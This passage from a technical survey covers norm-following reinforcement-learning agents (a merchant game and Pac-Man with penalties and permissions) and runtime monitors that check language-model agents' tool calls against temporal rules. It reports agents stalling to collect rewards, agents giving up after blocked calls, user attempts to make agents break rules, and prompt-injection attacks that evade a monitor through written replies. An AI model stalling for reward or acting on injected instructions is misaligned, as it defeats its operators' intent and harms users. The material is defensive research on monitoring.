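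Neufeld and colleagues call this procrastination. In their 2024 experiments, agents went round in cycles to collect more of these rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of *r* at every step forever is worth 10*r* now, so even a modest reward can outweigh the reward for the task.

### An example in which no reward works

Neufeld and colleagues used a small version of their merchant game to construct an example in which no reward is both large enough to make the agent obey and too small to make it stall. The map has a dangerous area, a rock and a tree. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource he extracts and 100 for each one he delivers to the market. The bolt forbids him to take wood, with the formula G(*tree* → ¬*extract*) and a reward of *r* per step.

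He starts in the dangerous area, where bandits are attacking him. Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies:

- Obey: he fights his way out, extracts ore from the rock, leaves the tree alone and delivers the ore.
- Take the wood: he does the same but also extracts wood, and delivers both.
- Stall: he keeps trying to escape from the bandits, which never works. After 15 attempts he reaches the damage limit and loses 50 points.

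If γ is the discount factor, the values of these policies are:

V(obey) = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + *r*(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

V(wood) = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + *r*(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − *r*γ⁴

V(stall) = *r*(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

Obeying beats taking the wood if *r*γ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives *r* > 50 + 100γ⁶, so *r* must exceed about 103.14 when γ = 0.9.

Obeying beats stalling if the merchant's earnings outweigh the five extra rewards he would get by staying longer:

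50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵ > *r*(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴)

With γ = 0.9, the left side is 85.66 and the bracket on the right is 1.428, so *r* must be below 59.99. No *r* can be both above 103.14 and below 59.99. The table gives the values for three possible rewards.

| Reward per step | Obey | Take the wood | Stall | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401.0 | 435.9 | 386.8 | Take the wood |
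| 80 | 596.4 | 611.6 | 625.0 | Stall |
| 110 | 791.8 | 787.3 | 863.2 | Stall |

The calculation assumes that the merchant loses only one reward when he takes the wood and still receives the later ones. In the original bolt, the automaton for this formula would enter a sink state, and he would lose every later reward too. That lowers the first bound from 103.14 to about 22, so with a reward of 40, obeying would be the best of the three policies.

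But the merchant can also stall by failing to escape once and then obeying, which earns him *r* now and delays everything else by one step. This is worth *r* + 0.9·V(obey), which exceeds V(obey) whenever *r* is above about 21.6. So no reward works with a sink either, although the two bounds on *r* are now close.

De Giacomo and colleagues' bolt lets a designer prevent stalling here by adding a fact, *Done*, that becomes true only at the end of an episode, and giving the reward only then. Stalling would then only postpone the reward, and any *r* above about 194 would make the merchant obey. However, after one breach he could no longer earn the reward, so he would have no reason to avoid others.

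### Penalties instead of rewards

With a normative restraining bolt, the formula in the example becomes F(*tree* ∧ *extract*), and the merchant loses *r* points each time he takes wood. The three values are now:

V(obey) = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ = 75.4

V(wood) = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ − *r*γ⁴ = 143.0 − 0.656*r*

V(stall) = −50γ¹⁵ = −10.3

Obeying still beats taking the wood only if the penalty *r* is above 103.14. But *r* no longer appears in the values of obeying and stalling, so there is no upper bound, and penalties of 110 and 1,000 both work.

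The reason is that rewarding every step without a breach is equivalent to giving the agent a reward of *r* at every step and subtracting *r* for each breach. The total reward before deductions depends only on how long the run lasts, so it encourages the agent to prolong the run. Only the deduction discourages breaches, and it is the only part the normative bolt keeps.

Agents can still stall under penalties if they can't make progress without breaking a rule. In the larger merchant game, the only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. Neufeld and colleagues found in 2025 that when the only norm was a ban on entering such areas, the merchant circled near his home until the episode timed out. This was reasonable given that norm, since it didn't require him to trade.

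### The pacifist merchant with separate penalties

In 2022, a single temporal specification could not make the merchant a pacifist who avoids danger where possible and hands over his goods when bandits attack. The 2024 bolt used two:

- F *danger*, with a penalty of 5.
- F(*danger* ∧ *attack* ∧ ¬*unload*), with a penalty of 120.

The second formula refers to an action, *unload*, so Neufeld and colleagues changed the original bolt so that its labels also include the agent's current action. They forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so he had to cross the first dangerous area.

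After 5,000 training episodes, the agent gave up its goods in the first area and avoided the second. In the first area, it lost 5 points and its goods by negotiating, but would have lost 125 points by fighting. A penalty of only 5 points was enough to keep it out of the second area because entering would also have meant losing either its goods again or another 120 points.

Neufeld and colleagues also tested a deadline. The merchant had to reach the market before sunset or lose 50 points, and he learned to take a shorter, less profitable route.

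### A permission that cancels a penalty

Adding a formula to an LTL specification can't make a forbidden act compliant, but adding a reward to a bolt can make it free of charge. Neufeld and colleagues banned the merchant from taking wood and permitted it if he had none:

- Ban: F(*tree* ∧ *extract*), with a penalty of 100.
- Permission: F(*tree* ∧ *extract* ∧ ¬*carrying*), with a reward of 100, where *carrying* means that he already has wood.

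When he takes his first piece of wood, both formulas become true and the amounts cancel, but only the ban applies if he takes a second. In the test, he took wood exactly once. The designer didn't have to rewrite the ban to include the exception.

This method requires the reward for a permission to equal the penalty it offsets, and it can go wrong when permissions overlap. Suppose one rule lets ambulances on call pass red lights and another lets any vehicle pass if a police officer waves it through. If each permission carries a reward of 100, an ambulance on call that is waved through loses 100 for passing the red light and gains 200. It would have a reason to look for red lights with police officers. To prevent this, the designer has to combine the two permissions into one formula or add a further penalty for cases where both apply.

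The 2024 tests are demonstrations on single maps, and Neufeld and colleagues report the path the merchant learned in each. Finding penalties by trial and error gets harder as the number of norms grows.

### Computing the penalties from a ranking

The ordered normative restraining bolt, which won a distinguished paper award at the IJCAI conference in 2025, lets the designer rank the norms instead of choosing penalties. The method has four steps:

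1. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds the policies that are optimal for some choice of penalties.
2. From these, the designer's software selects the policy with the fewest expected violations of the top norm. It breaks ties by the second norm, then the third, and so on.
3. Linear programming finds the smallest penalties that make this policy better than all the others.
4. The agent trains with these penalties.

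Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind always exists, and that any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties is one. Later violations count for less, as in their result for norms that don't conflict. The guarantee covers only optimal policies, so an agent that has not finished learning may do worse.

The main test has two conflicting norms. The merchant must above all reach the market before sunset, but must also avoid dangerous areas. The computed penalties were 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The merchant crossed the first dangerous area because he had to, avoided the second, and arrived in time.

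The more important norm thus has the smaller penalty. This makes sense because a penalty only has to supply the incentive the game doesn't already provide. The merchant earns points for delivering goods, so he already has a reason to go to the market. The penalty for entering dangerous areas has to outweigh the extra resources on the more dangerous route.

For the pacifist norms and the ban on wood, the computed penalties can be compared with those from 2024:

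| Norm | Chosen by hand in 2024 | Computed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of dangerous areas (pacifist) | 5 | 2.9 |
| Hand over goods when attacked (pacifist) | 120 | 67.7 |
| Don't take wood | 100 | 88.1 |

The ban on dangerous areas needs a penalty of 2.9 in one set of norms and 57.5 in another. In the pacifist set, the duty to hand over goods already makes entering dangerous areas less rewarding. The penalty for a norm therefore can't be worked out in isolation, and adding a norm may change the penalties needed for the others.

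Computing the two penalties for the sunset test took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies found in the first step grows exponentially with the number of states, so this method is impractical for much larger environments.

### A permission that starts later

The ordered bolt can also turn norms on and off after training. The agent learns a separate estimate of future violations for each norm. To choose an action, it multiplies each estimate by that norm's penalty and adds the results to its expected reward. Setting a norm's penalty to zero suspends the norm.

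Neufeld and colleagues tested this with the ban on taking wood and the permission for a merchant who has none to take some. The penalty and the matching reward were both 88.1, but the permission took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree without taking wood. Once the permission was in force, he took wood from a later tree and then obeyed the ban for the rest of the journey.

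The merchant could use the permission without further training only because he had already learned an estimate for it. An unforeseen permission would still require training. The stored estimates also assume that the agent keeps following its old policy, so switching a norm on or off may not lead to the best policy for the new set of norms.

### Six sets of norms for Pac-Man

The merchant's method stores a value for every state and action, and large environments have too many states for that. At a conference in Lisbon in July 2026, Neufeld and colleagues presented a version that uses neural networks, which they had tested in the arcade game Pac-Man.

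Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses one point per step. Two ghosts wander at random, and if he collides with one, he loses 500 points and the game ends. After eating either of the two power pellets, he can briefly eat ghosts for 200 points each. He can eat at most four per game, and an agent without norms eats nearly that many.

Neufeld and colleagues used three norms and a permission:

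- Vegan: don't eat ghosts.
- Blue permission: eating blue ghosts is allowed.
- Hungry: eat a ghost before reaching a score of 100.
- Penalty: after eating a ghost, stop for one turn.

These form six sets: vegan alone, vegan with the blue permission ("vegetarian"), hungry alone, hungry with vegan, hungry with vegetarian, and hungry with vegan and the penalty. Hungry has priority where it conflicts with vegan.

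The agents learned with two algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate the return of each action, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Both received the state of each norm's automaton as part of their input.

Since computing the penalties was infeasible, Neufeld and colleagues searched for them. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 and scored the resulting behaviour on points and compliance. Each step up in rank multiplied a norm's weight in this score by ten. When the hungry and vegetarian norms were combined, a larger multiplier would have slightly reduced violations of the hungry norm but greatly increased violations of the vegetarian norm.

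The final evaluation used 20 trained policies for each algorithm and set of norms, and ran each policy for 10,000 episodes. The table gives the average number of violations per game, with the figure for an agent trained without norms in brackets.

| Set of norms | Violation | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Eats a ghost | 0.009 (3.71) | 0.005 (3.64) |
| Vegetarian | Eats an orange ghost | 0.053 (1.85) | 0.024 (1.82) |
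| Hungry | Reaches 100 points without eating a ghost | 0.121 (0.65) | 0.056 (0.73) |
| Hungry and vegan | Reaches 100 points without eating a ghost | 0.406 (0.65) | 0.036 (0.73) |
| | Eats a ghost | 0.093 (3.71) | 1.032 (3.64) |
| Hungry and vegetarian | Reaches 100 points without eating a ghost | 0.173 (0.65) | 0.048 (0.73) |
| | Eats an orange ghost | 0.206 (1.85) | 0.400 (1.82) |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | Reaches 100 points without eating a ghost | 0.119 (0.65) | 0.033 (0.73) |
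| | Eats a ghost | 0.860 (3.71) | 1.099 (3.64) |
| | Doesn't stop after eating a ghost | 0 (3.43) | 0.003 (3.39) |

The results are clearest for the vegan norm. The DQN agent ate about one ghost every 112 games, and the PPO agent one every 208. The DQN agent's average score fell from 1,490 to 869 because it gave up the points for eating ghosts, but its win rate rose from 84% to 93%.

### When every choice breaks a rule

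When the hungry and vegan norms both apply, Pac-Man can't pass 100 points without breaking one of them. Since the hungry norm has priority, the best he can do is eat exactly one ghost early on. PPO came close to this, averaging 1.03 ghosts eaten per game with few violations of the hungry norm.

DQN won only 18% of its games. It violated the hungry norm in about 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. It therefore did neither in about half of its games, which is possible only if its score never reached 100 in those games and the deadline for eating a ghost never arrived.

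This may be another form of stalling. Pac-Man influences his own score, so he can delay a deadline that depends on it, whereas the merchant couldn't delay sunset. But a ghost may have caught him early in many of these games, and the averages don't distinguish the two explanations. DQN also used penalties that the search had chosen for PPO, so its poor result doesn't show that it can't handle the conflict.

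The DQN agents never broke the duty to stop after eating a ghost, and the PPO agents broke it after about one ghost in 340. Without norms, agents stopped after only about 7% of the ghosts they ate. This is good evidence that a learning agent can respond to its own violations, although giving up one turn is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up all one's goods.

### Does the agent use its permission?

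Under the vegetarian norms, an agent should avoid orange ghosts but keep eating blue ones, since they are worth 200 points each. The DQN agents ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, slightly more than the 1.85 eaten without norms. The PPO agents ate only 0.73, compared with 1.82 without norms. They complied with the prohibition more often than the DQN agents did, but they also passed up many of the blue ghosts they were permitted to eat. Their average score was 963, while DQN's was 1,214.

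Neufeld and colleagues think this is probably because PPO has more difficulty using the features it receives to tell the ghosts apart. If an agent is unsure of a ghost's colour and faces a large penalty for eating an orange one, it does better to leave both ghosts alone.

The other results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When the agents also had to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, PPO ate 1.79 blue ghosts per game and 0.40 orange ones, so it could distinguish them fairly well with the same kind of features. The penalties for the vegetarian norms were also found by a search with DQN and may have been too high for PPO. A search with PPO on the same norms would help to separate these explanations.

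The search didn't always find the best penalties for DQN either. For hungry with vegetarian, a different set of penalties reduced DQN's violations of the hungry norm from 0.173 to 0.078 per game, and the number of orange ghosts it ate from 0.206 to 0.052. DQN's use of the permission hardly changed.

### Learning from the screen

The agents in these tests received 83 features of the game, such as the locations of the ghosts and the nearest food. Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on screen images and the automaton states. These agents ate fewer than one ghost per 1,000 games under the vegan norm. Under the vegetarian norms, they ate 1.58 blue ghosts and 0.10 orange ones per game. Vulnerable ghosts turn very pale, which makes their colours harder to distinguish.

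With the hungry norm alone, the image-based agents violated it in about 14% of games and won only 65%, although the best policy won 86%. Training failed for the three norm sets that combine hungry with other norms. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and receiving the penalty at 100 points, which makes it hard for the agent to connect the two, especially when eating a ghost brings an immediate penalty.

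Even in these tests, the labels came from the game rather than the images, so the agents never faced false breaches like the robot arm's.

### Comparison with other methods

Neufeld and colleagues compare their agents with two methods that use answer set programming, but only on the vegan and vegetarian norms. Adam and Eiter introduced "policy fixes" in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*. When a trained agent is about to violate a norm, a planner searches for a small change to its behaviour that restores compliance. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues built such fixes into the training of neural networks in *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (2025).

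| Method | Vegan: violations | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt with DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| Restraining bolt with PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| *OFTEN-DEEPRL* | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

Under the vegan norm, the bolts did better on both points and violations. Under the vegetarian norms, neither bolt beat *OFTEN-DEEPRL* on both, since the DQN bolt scored more points but committed more violations and the PPO bolt did the reverse. The bolts also trained for more steps, but they need no model of how the game works. Both rivals require someone to write an abstract model of the game and its norms, and planning makes each of their training steps considerably slower.

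Methods that reason about norms directly have a different advantage in that they can explain an agent's choices. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) adapts the normative supervisor for a simulated taxi that must take its passenger to a destination but head for safety in a hurricane. The adapted supervisor can tell the passenger which obligations each action would meet or break. The taxi delivered 98% of its passengers without supervision and 55% with it, because the supervised taxi sometimes waited in a safe place until the episode ended.

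## When is a plain temporal constraint enough for an agent?

Much of what a temporal formula leaves out may not matter to an agent. A self-driving car, for example, only has to park in the right places. It doesn't have to understand the parking rule the way a driver who wants to contest a fine does.

### The case for plain constraints

A policy only has to produce actions. If two sets of norms have the same compliant runs, an agent can obey either in the same way, so it loses nothing when they share a compliance specification. Alechina and colleagues showed that even the Privacy Act can be reduced to three short formulas. The engineer does the legal reasoning needed to write them, so the agent doesn't have to.

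In return, the engineer can use model checkers, automata and shields that already accept LTL. Neufeld and colleagues turned to LTL in 2022 because the tools of the time seemed unable to integrate deontic logic closely with reinforcement learning. They concluded, with qualifications, that methods for safe learning can also teach agents to follow norms.

Temporal constraints can also come with guarantees. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, considers a gate that checks actions one at a time before they take effect and blocks any that would complete a bad prefix. No bad prefix can then occur, because the empty run is safe and every action the gate releases keeps the run safe. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's training or goals, so it holds even for an agent that nobody understands.

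This guarantee covers only safety properties, but many practical rules are safety properties. *Agentproof*, a tool for checking agents' workflows, supports only safety formulas. *Agentproof* (2026) reports that all 15 practical policies in its evaluation could be written as safety formulas, though that is a small sample.

The case for plain constraints depends on four conditions:

- The agent can avoid breaking the rules.
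- The rules don't conflict.
- Whoever writes the formula knows the exceptions in advance.
- The labels record what the rules are about.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as one that issues refunds. Several recent systems check each proposed call against temporal rules before the tool runs.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, in which each rule is a contract made up of two LTLf formulas. The assumption describes what the agent's surroundings must supply, and the guarantee describes what the agent must then do. The formulas are built from simple tests, such as checks on which tool the agent tries to use, with which arguments, and how often it has used that tool before.

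One contract forbids refunds before an approval and limits them to $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent rejects the call before any money moves. Depending on the contract, it only blocks the call, redirects the agent to a safe alternative, or refers the matter to a human. It also sends the model an explanation, for example that the model has to check the refund policy first. A duty to do something later, such as G(*refund* → F *confirm*), stays open until the session ends. ContrAgent then reminds the agent, and records a violation if the agent still doesn't comply.

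Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a collection of customer-service tasks, some of which the company's written procedure forbids. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and tested it on 40 tasks in each of seven domains.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
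| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

ContrAgent's advantage was greatest for long procedures. The agent completed 18% of the permitted tasks with ten or more constraints when the procedure was in its prompt, and all of them under ContrAgent.

The same contracts did less well on recorded runs, detecting only 75% of the 5,435 unsafe runs that Xiao and colleagues replayed. The researchers attribute the misses to requirements that the contracts don't cover.

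Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a system called Agent-C in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. It enforces rules such as identifying a customer before looking up her order, and it intervenes while the model is still writing its tool call. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C discards it and makes the model try again, up to a limit.

In 17 retail tasks, a user tried to get the agent to break the rules. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the rules in 24% of these tasks and did what the user wanted in 29%. With Agent-C, the figures were 100% and 0%. The 100% follows from the design, because Agent-C never runs a call that breaks one of its rules. The more informative result is that the agent remained useful. On 115 ordinary retail tasks, the share that Claude completed within the rules rose from 76.5% to 80.5% with Agent-C.

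Agent-C and ContrAgent can both handle an exception if somebody writes it into a rule's condition. For example, Agent-C's refund rule requires the money to go to the original payment method or to a gift card. Neither system has rules that grant permissions, although ContrAgent can test whether the caller holds one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, state that their rules only flag violations. On 152 labelled runs, their system detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. After it blocks a call, the operator can stop the run, ask the user for approval, or restore an earlier state and let the agent make a new plan.

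All three systems use the formulas to block actions instead of to set rewards. This avoids two problems the merchant and Pac-Man agents had: nobody has to find the right penalties, and the agent earns no reward by stalling. But the agent can still give up. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after ContrAgent blocked a call.

### Breaches that the agent can't avoid

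In their AIhub article, Neufeld and Ciabattoni describe a car that must keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind comes closer, the car should slow down to leave more room in front. If *close* means that another vehicle is within ten metres, the driver behind can make G¬*close* false at any time. It then stays false whatever the car does, and adding the duty to slow down makes no difference.

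A gate can usually keep a language-model agent from violating a constraint by refusing the forbidden call. But if the formula is badly chosen, the agent can still violate it permanently. Ferrando considers a monitor for G¬*unapproved*, where *unapproved* means that the agent has just requested something without approval. Even though the gate blocks the request, the agent has already made it, so the formula stays false. If the gate blocks calls whenever the formula is false, it will reject every later request, including approved ones.

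Ferrando's solution is to check only whether the current request obeys the rule, given what has happened so far. In his tests, an agent that had tried to publish a secret could still publish a harmless report. ContrAgent achieves the same by removing rejected calls from its trace. Restarting the monitor after each rejection would be riskier, because it would also erase the record of earlier approvals.

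Omissions are harder to handle because a gate can stop a forbidden act but can't make the agent perform a required one. If a customer must get a confirmation immediately after her refund, ContrAgent can reject every other call until the agent sends it, but the agent may end the session instead. Agent-C ends such a session in an error state. The customer still has no confirmation, and the broken formula doesn't specify what should happen next. The contrary-to-duty problem therefore carries over from the merchant game to language models, mainly when the agent has a duty to act.

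A single verdict on all the rules also does not show how serious a breach was. Xiao and colleagues scored recorded customer-service sessions in three domains, where Claude 3.7 attempted each task four times. It completed no task all four times without breaking a rule. However, almost all its otherwise successful sessions broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule was left out of the scoring, it completed 19% to 59% of the tasks all four times, depending on the domain.

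### Rules that conflict

Suppose one contract requires the agent's next call after a refund to notify the customer, and another requires it to record the refund in the accounts:

- G(*refund* → X *notify*)
- G(*refund* → X *record*)

ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so it allows the refund. The agent makes one call at a time, so whichever tool it tries next breaks one of the contracts. ContrAgent will reject every call from then on.

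ContrAgent checks its contracts for conflicts in advance by testing whether they can all apply and be satisfied together. It would miss this conflict, because a run without refunds satisfies both contracts. Engineers could find it by adding F *refund* to the check. In general, they would also need to test combinations of triggers, because some rules, like those about vehicles and emergencies in the park, conflict only when two things happen at once.

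One could solve the problem by ranking the two duties, as Neufeld and colleagues did for the merchant who had to cross a dangerous area to arrive in time. A list of formulas that must all be true contains no such ranking. This limit applies equally to language models and small learning agents, and it may matter more in companies where several departments write rules for the same agent.

### Exceptions that come later

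*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that forbids its agents to export regulated datasets. Suppose its compliance office later allows exports with a signed waiver. In ContrAgent, an engineer would have to rewrite the ban. The paper's system, AgenticRei, has explicit permissions, so she could add one for agents with a waiver and give it priority over the ban.

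AgenticRei can also extend a rule to new cases without changing the rule. For example, once someone declares that genetic test results are protected health information, a ban on reading such information covers them too. A temporal formula could be equally flexible if it used a label *health*, but the reasoning about what counts as health information would then happen outside the formula.

Amendments are still less of a problem here than in reinforcement learning, because a gate can start using a new formula without retraining. The engineer only has to be careful if she changes the rules mid-session. Suppose a new rule requires a security review before any export, and the agent lawfully exported a dataset an hour ago without one. If she runs the new automaton on the whole session, that export will already have put it in its sink state. If she starts it at the time of the amendment, a review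 from this morning will not count. Legislators handle this problem with transitional provisions, and she would need something similar.

### Labels that leave something out

According to Ferrando, labels are sufficient exactly when any two histories with the same labels have the same correct verdict. If two histories have the same labels but only one is lawful, no monitor that receives only the labels can judge both correctly.

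He tested this with an agent that needs approval for an incident before sending a report about it. The agent made eight requests to send reports, six of which broke a rule:

| What the labels include | Unlawful reports sent | Lawful reports blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, reports and incident numbers | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Approvals and reports only | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Reports and incident numbers only | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

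Without incident numbers, the agent could send a report about one incident using the approval for another. The approvals were the gate's only evidence that a report was lawful.

Plain LTL is awkward for rules about "the same incident" because each basic fact is simply true or false, so it needs a separate fact for each incident. Li and colleagues use variables in their rules instead. In one of their examples, driving software has to validate an estimate of the camera's motion before using it to find moving objects. A formula that required only some earlier validation would be true even if the agent had validated a different file, but a rule with a variable can require both steps to concern the same file. Agent-C compares the arguments of different calls for the same reason. These systems extend plain LTL with a way to refer to data, but they don't add a way to grant permissions.

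Even a plausible label can miss part of a rule. The refund policy in Kamath and colleagues' test allows refunds to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Their published condition checks only that the payment identifier contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool checks who owns the card, a customer could have the money sent to someone else's card.

Some harms don't appear in tool calls. In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on GPT-4o and found that ContrAgent reduced the success rate from 47.7% to 11.1% without a component that detects the hidden instructions. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because the agent did the damage in its written reply. Limits on rates can also be hard to express. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal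 methods for fact-checking, notes that a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window has no direct translation into the usual temporal logic of past events.

This is probably the hardest of the four conditions to meet for language-model agents. The merchant game's designers chose both the norms and the labels, so they could make them fit, apart from some trouble with actions. An agent that writes emails can do harm in ways that no fixed list of facts covers. Deontic logic would give the same wrong verdicts from the same labels, so this problem is not a reason to prefer it.

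### Allowed and unregulated acts

People who supervise an agent may also need to know which rule applied to an act. AgenticRei judges each call to be permitted, prohibited, or denied by default. Suppose one rule permits agents to read public documents, another prohibits them from deleting user records, and no rule mentions renaming a calendar. AgenticRei would by default deny a request to rename a calendar. A compliance specification would treat this request the same as a request to read a public document.

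Denials by default can help a company find gaps in its rules, but they aren't a reliable sign of a gap, because AgenticRei also denies a call by default when its own software fails or takes too long. The prototype only simulates checking signed credentials, and Joshi and colleagues have so far reported only its speed, less than 10 milliseconds per decision, so there is no evidence yet that agents behave better under AgenticRei than under temporal rules.

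### Explaining a choice

Temporal rules are enough to explain many refusals. For instance, Li and colleagues' system identifies the rule and the call that broke it. But explaining why an agent chose one lawful option over another requires comparing the alternatives.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) makes such comparisons for a program that schedules nurses under twenty rules with penalties. An understaffed shift carries a penalty of 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, and failing to give a nurse two consecutive days off carries a penalty of 3. When someone asks why a nurse has a particular shift, the program works out what would have happened with a different one and checks for penalties. It might answer that any other shift would have gone against her wishes.

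Temporal formulas with separate penalties could support the same kind of answer. They are less useful when one rule overrides another. If an engineer writes an exception for ambulances into the red-light rule, the formula no longer shows that a separate permission, perhaps from a different authority, overrode a general ban.

### Assigning blame

After something goes wrong, investigators may ask who authorised the agent's action. AgenticRei records the rule that decided each call and a code that identifies the version of the rules in force. An engineer could store each version of a temporal formula in the same way, but if the formula merges several norms, the record won't show which norm decided the call.

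Investigators also have to decide whether the agent or its environment caused the problem. A compliance specification doesn't show whom a norm binds, but ContrAgent's contracts separate the agent's duties from what its environment must supply. For example, a designer might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and require the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limit. If the service supplies a false authorisation, the agent is not at fault for relying on it. Temporal formulas alone are enough to assign fault this way, as long as somebody specifies which facts each party controls.

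However, ContrAgent can excuse too much when it scores finished sessions, because it counts a contract as violated only if the assumption holds for the whole session. Suppose the agent pays a refund above the limit at step 2, and the policy service supplies a false authorisation at step 9. The assumption then fails for the session, so the refund does not count as a violation of this contract. A court would judge the refund by the circumstances at step 2.
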